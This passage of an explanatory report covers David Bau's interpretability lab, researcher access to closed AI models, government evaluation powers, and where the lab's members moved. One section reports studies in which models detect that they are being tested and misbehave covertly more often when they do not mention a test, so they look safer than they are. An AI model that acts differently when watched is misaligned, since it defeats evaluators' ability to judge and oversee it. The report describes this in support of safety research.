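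An audit could find things that a service like NDIF can't. Auditors would examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally, and would check that the model they tested is the one the public gets. They would look for mismatches like the one in Perplexity's compressed version of DeepSeek R1, which censored topics that the full version discussed. But auditors mainly verify a company's claims and publish conclusions, leaving out confidential details. They wouldn't usually publish an experiment that a rival group could repeat, or spend a year on a question that nobody at the company had thought to ask. Bau wants outside access for that kind of research, so audits would complement the proposal but not replace it.

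Some evaluators already say they can't do their job without seeing activations. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which can make them look safer than they are. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing statements about being tested raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting them lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

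That experiment needed access to the model's reasoning but not its activations. For activations, Apollo Research relies on Anthropic's study of Mythos Preview. The model mentioned 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but tools that read its activations found signs of this awareness 6.5% of the time. This is good evidence that activations can reveal something the text doesn't, though the signs alone don't prove that the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic was also studying its own closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the study. Apollo Research asks that outside evaluators get the same kinds of access that a company's own evaluators used. It has an interest in the outcome because it does such evaluations itself.

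### What governments can demand

In 2024 neither Britain nor the United States required companies to give outside researchers any access, according to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). The European Union's AI Act imposed duties on developers, including risk assessments, but set no minimum conditions for outside research.

Governments have since gained more access for themselves. Some companies have let government institutes, including those in Britain and the United States, test their models before release. Brundage and colleagues say a few of these arrangements also gave access to a model's chain of thought and internal company documents. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a June 2026 White House order under which the US government can preview the most capable models before any other partner. The preview is voluntary, and the threshold for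 which models it covers is classified.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). Under the code of practice that accompanies the law, a company's own evaluators should have access to activations and gradients where appropriate. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to specify the access that outside evaluators need for the most advanced evaluations too.

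These powers belong to officials and the evaluators they work with, and don't give a university lab a right to study Claude or GPT-6. A government can also take access away. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used an export-control order to force Anthropic to take two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. If academics had been running experiments on those models through a shared service, their work would presumably have stopped too. Bau counts the ability to withdraw a model as a safety advantage, but it also means that research on the model can be interrupted.

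### What became of the three recommendations

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after Bau and colleagues made their submission. They had asked for lasting funding for interpretability research, a working group on standards at NIST, and computing power reserved for interpretability.

The plan's research recommendations come close to what the submission requested. AGORA's text of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake. It recommends a technology programme on interpretability, control and robustness, led by DARPA together with the NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It also recommends prioritising these subjects in the next national research plan and holding a hackathon in which academics test AI systems for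 transparency and security flaws. Other groups had also called for interpretability funding, so the overlap doesn't show that the submission influenced the plan. The plan's interpretability recommendations don't mention NDIF.

NIST doesn't appear to have created the working group to set standards for access to models' internals. The plan gives NIST's centre a role in the DARPA programme, but its recommendations on interpretability don't include such a group. A later policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, mentions the group only as something that researchers had recommended.

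The plan supports the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers computing time, data and training. It also calls for technology companies to share more of their computers and models through NAIRR, but it doesn't reserve any of these resources for interpretability. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI* that by May 2026 NAIRR had supported more than 600 projects but was meeting only a fraction of the demand. They cite an estimate that private companies invest about $23,000 in AI for every dollar that goes to NAIRR, and they urge Congress to pass the bill that would make the programme permanent.

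The plan also calls open models essential for academic research, because scientists often need a model's weights and training data. But it lets each developer decide whether to release them, so it puts no pressure on companies with closed models.

### Has any company opened a closed model?

No company appears to have opened the internals of a closed model to outside academics, through NDIF or otherwise. NDIF still describes itself as a host for open-weight models.

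The nearest exceptions involve safety organizations, not universities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) records that Anthropic gave employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit, though this may not have included activations. According to a comment on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from mid-2026, OpenAI let the evaluation group METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Removing safeguards reveals more of a model's capabilities but doesn't show how the model works internally.

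Bau argues in his memo that companies would benefit from granting this kind of access, because developers would invest more in products built on models they could inspect and control. So far no company seems to have been persuaded. Bucknall and Trager had warned that the cost of running such a service could deter companies unless outside research brought them something in return. A company that grants no access also avoids the risks of theft and misuse, while the public bears much of the harm from any flaw that nobody found.

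A company that opened every model it sells might still leave out its most important ones. In late June 2026, according to *Model access for third-parties*, the public had no access to the companies' most powerful internal models, and hardly any outside researchers could use them. These models most need outside scrutiny, but their theft or misuse would also do the most harm.

The post argues that safety researchers outside the companies should get the same models as employees, mainly to speed up their own work. One commenter replies that access for studying the models is comparably important and requires different tools, including interfaces to the models' internals. Frazier and Rozenshtein more modestly propose that the US government survey the leading companies every quarter about their most capable systems, including those used only internally. The government could keep the answers confidential,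 so outside scientists might still not know which models existed.

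## Where have the lab's students and postdocs gone?

Most are still at the lab. Bau's CV, as it stood before October 2026, lists eleven doctoral students and seven postdocs, and gives new jobs for only three, all former postdocs. Aaron Mueller is a professor at Boston University. Samuel Marks and Chris Wendler are research scientists at companies, Marks at Anthropic and Wendler at World Labs, which builds AI models of three-dimensional scenes.

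The table follows the CV and adds the year each student started, where the student or the university has published it.

| Person | Role in the lab | Best-known work with Bau | Position on the CV (before October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaron Mueller | Postdoc | MIB benchmark | Professor, Boston University |
| Samuel Marks | Postdoc | Sparse feature circuits | Research scientist, Anthropic |
| Chris Wendler | Postdoc | Search for forbidden topics | Research scientist, World Labs |
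| Natalie Shapira | Postdoc | *Agents of Chaos* | Postdoc in the lab |
| Gabriele Sarti | Postdoc | *Agents of Chaos* (co-author) | Postdoc in the lab |
| Benno Krojer | Postdoc | No joint paper on the CV yet | Postdoc in the lab |
| Sheng-Yu Wang | Postdoc | Editing image generators, before joining | Due to start in October 2026 |
| Eric Todd | PhD student from 2022 | Function vectors | Student |
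| Nikhil Prakash | PhD student from 2022 | Lookbacks | Student |
| Arnab Sen Sharma | PhD student from 2022 | Filter heads | Student |
| Koyena Pal | PhD student from 2022 | Reading upcoming words from one hidden state | Student |
| David Atkinson | PhD student from 2023 | Editing facts in Mamba (co-author) | Student |
| Sheridan Feucht | PhD student from 2023 | Two routes for copying words | Student |
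| Rohit Gandikota | PhD student from 2023 | Erasing concepts from image generators | Student |
| Alex Loftus | PhD student from 2024 | NNsight and NDIF | Student |
| Andy Arditi | PhD student | No joint paper on the CV yet | Student |
| Grace Proebsting | PhD student | No joint paper on the CV yet | Student |
| Kevin Lu | PhD student | Testing whether erased concepts are really gone | Student |
| Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman | Master's student | NNsight and NDIF | Not given |

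In the last column, "student" means that the CV lists the person as Bau's student and gives no later job, since it doesn't mark which students have graduated. University pages support the label for several of them. The Khoury College pages *Arnab Sen Sharma* and *Rohit Gandikota* still listed both as doctoral students in May 2026, and the pages *Nikhil Prakash* and *Koyena Pal* did the same in April. The page *Eric Todd* is a year older. Feucht and Atkinson each have a paper with Bau at a 2026 conference.

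It's also unlikely that one of the lab's students has become a professor unnoticed. Khoury News' *Khoury PhD students, postdocs make the jump to professor in 2026* (2026) profiles seven people from the college who started faculty jobs that autumn, and Bau advised none of them. Byron Wallace co-advised one, Hye Sun Yun, who went to Lafayette College in Pennsylvania.

### What three departures can show

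Very little. Suppose that in the long run a share $p$ of the people who leave the lab go to companies. The chance that at least two of the first three do so is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If $p$ is one half, this comes to one half, so a coin toss would produce the result so far half the time. A standard 95% confidence interval for $p$ runs from about 9% to 99%. Even this interval assumes that the three are typical, but they were all postdocs, who already had doctorates and held temporary jobs.

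More people should leave the lab soon. Todd, Prakash, Sen Sharma and Pal all started in 2022, and *Koyena Pal Resume* gives May 2027 as the date of Pal's degree. If all four finish around then, the number of people who have left will more than double within a year, and the lab will have its first evidence about where its doctoral graduates go.

### MIT students and other collaborators

Bau's CV also lists master's theses and undergraduate projects, but it mixes people from MIT and Northeastern without labeling them. William Peebles, for example, worked with Bau on using a GAN to edit people's own photographs, and their joint papers date from 2019, three years before Bau joined Northeastern. Kevin Meng, who co-led the work on ROME, was an MIT undergraduate. The CV lists no later job for either, and their careers wouldn't be evidence about the Northeastern lab anyway.

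Fiotto-Kaufman belongs to the Northeastern group, though not as a doctoral student or postdoc. He wrote a master's thesis on interpreting image generators, helped with a 2023 paper on erasing concepts from them, and then led the work on NNsight. He and Loftus are joint first authors of the paper that introduced it. People can do important work in this lab without pursuing a PhD, perhaps because so much of that work is software. Kerem Şahin finished a master's thesis on in-context learning in spring 2026 and is first author of a paper on the same subject at a leading language-processing conference that year. Giordano Rogers, whom the CV lists under undergraduate research, is second author of the filter-heads paper.

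These lists are a good record of whom Bau has formally supervised, but they leave out some of the group's frequent collaborators. Can Rager, for example, is first author of both DeepSeek audits, and Jannik Brinkmann is a co-author of *In-Context Algebra* and the NNsight paper.

### Courses and workshops

The lab also reaches people who never join it. In January 2020, while still at MIT, Bau ran a short course called Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks with Yonatan Belinkov, Julius Adebayo and others. Bau writes on his home page that most introductory courses teach students how to train a network but not how to study it afterwards. The course covered ways of explaining a network's decisions, resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, and fairness. The organizers posted programming exercises for each topic online for anyone to use.

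Northeastern at first taught interpretability as one topic in a general deep learning course. Pal was a teaching assistant for that course in autumn 2022, when the syllabus also covered standard subjects such as backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each weight. By January 2026, Bau was teaching a course called Neural Mechanics, with Prakash as a teaching assistant.

Researchers in the region also meet at the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI), named for the branch of the field that tries to explain a network's computation step by step. The first workshop took place in Boston in August 2024, and Bau gave the closing keynote. A year later, he opened the second with a talk called "Welcome to NEMI", and Prakash presented his work. Such meetings can lead to jobs. Prakash and Gabriele Sarti organized a social event for interpretability researchers at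 a 2024 conference in Vienna, and Sarti has since become a postdoc in the lab.

Bau has also taught at other universities, lecturing in a Berkeley course on understanding language models in 2023 and in Stanford's course on mechanistic interpretability in 2026. Between March 2023 and November 2025 he spoke at five retreats in Essex, Massachusetts, for Harvard's AI safety community, the first held jointly with MIT. He has served on the doctoral committees of seven students at other universities, including Oxford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. One was Sheng-Yu Wang, whom Bau has since recruited as a postdoc. Another was Fazl Barez, who evidently doesn't share Bau's optimism. As lead author of the 2026 survey, Barez doubted whether current methods for studying internals are good enough to catch serious failures.

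Prakash, a student in the lab, also trained outside it. In June 2023 he took part in ARENA, a programme that trains engineers for research on AI alignment, and he then worked with Neel Nanda in a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. This was a year before the NNsight paper appeared, so at that stage he was learning from the field's independent courses rather than supplying their tools.

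### Fellowships and a lie-detection contest

NDIF offers engineering fellowships, which Bau advertises on his home page alongside openings for graduate students and postdocs. The fellowships suit the project because a shared service needs engineers who can keep large models running as well as researchers who can design experiments, and a university department mostly trains researchers.

In 2026 NDIF and the research group Cadenza Labs launched Aletheia's Quest, a contest to detect lies told by AI. It was under way by August, with a public leaderboard. The subject suits the lab, which argues that a model good at deceiving people can't be caught from its answers alone. In June, Bau had given a talk entitled "What Does an AI Think That the AI Does Not Say?" A contest lets outsiders compare their ideas on the same problem, which researchers rarely do when each team designs its own test. But a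 leaderboard measures success only on the contest's own examples, so a detector could rank highly by picking up on some accidental feature of them, much as probes on untrained networks could tell positive film reviews from negative ones.

### When a lab member joins a closed company

Marks now works for a company whose closed models Bau wants outside scientists to be able to study. His move is in tension with the lab's case for public science, but he is so far the only former postdoc known to have joined such a company.

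Publications offer weak evidence of what public research loses when researchers move to closed companies. Mueller and Wendler co-authored both Şahin's paper and a February 2026 preprint from the lab about protein-folding networks. Marks appears on none of the lab's 2026 conference papers, nor on any of the manuscripts that the CV lists as under review. He co-authored a survey published in a journal in March 2026, but its first version dates from 2024. This difference could mean that moving to a closed company cut Marks off from university colleagues, or that he took up other problems. The CV also doesn't say when any of the three left, so Wendler may have done the work before leaving.

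The move may also do some good, because the lab's methods can be useful on Claude only if somebody inside Anthropic knows them. A former postdoc brings practical skills that are hard to learn from papers, such as knowing which controls an experiment needs. Better experiments could also make Anthropic's activation-based monitors more reliable.

Methods also spread without anyone changing jobs, which weakens this argument. Bau presented ROME and MEMIT at a Google research seminar in January 2023. In April 2025, a month after the submission to the White House, he gave a talk to Anthropic's interpretability team titled "A Third Way for AI". Gandikota is still a student, but companies have adopted some of his findings, according to Khoury College. Even if hiring spreads the methods further and makes a company's models safer, it doesn't give outsiders the access Bau wants.

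Prakash went to industry only for an internship, spending the summer of 2025 at Apple studying how language models do mathematics. He and three co-authors published the work that December as *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, which describes how to improve a model's mathematical reasoning by updating selected parts of the network. He then returned to Northeastern. Apple gained his skills and the public could read the results, although the paper is about making models more capable rather than more transparent.

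Bau's CV lists the three new jobs but doesn't explain why anyone moved. Salary, computing power, family or an interesting problem could each be the reason. Members who are still in the lab have said more about what they value. Todd wrote in January 2025 that he was excited about NDIF's mission. According to Khoury College's *Gabriele Sarti*, Sarti cares deeply about "trustworthy, democratic access" to the inner workings of AI systems.

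The lab's students and postdocs don't all share the worries about advanced AI that motivate some of its funders. Loftus described himself in a forum comment as "fairly skeptical about the existential risk stuff", the idea that AI could destroy humanity, and pointed out how easy it is in practice to shut down a language model. Atkinson, by contrast, came to the lab from Epoch, a research group where he had studied when and how advanced AI might arrive. People with such different views could take or turn down the same job for different reasons.

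People also move from industry into the lab. Sen Sharma had been a software engineer at Samsung Research, and Atkinson had worked at an agricultural start-up before Epoch. Bau also came to research from industry. Counting only departures therefore exaggerates what universities lose to companies.
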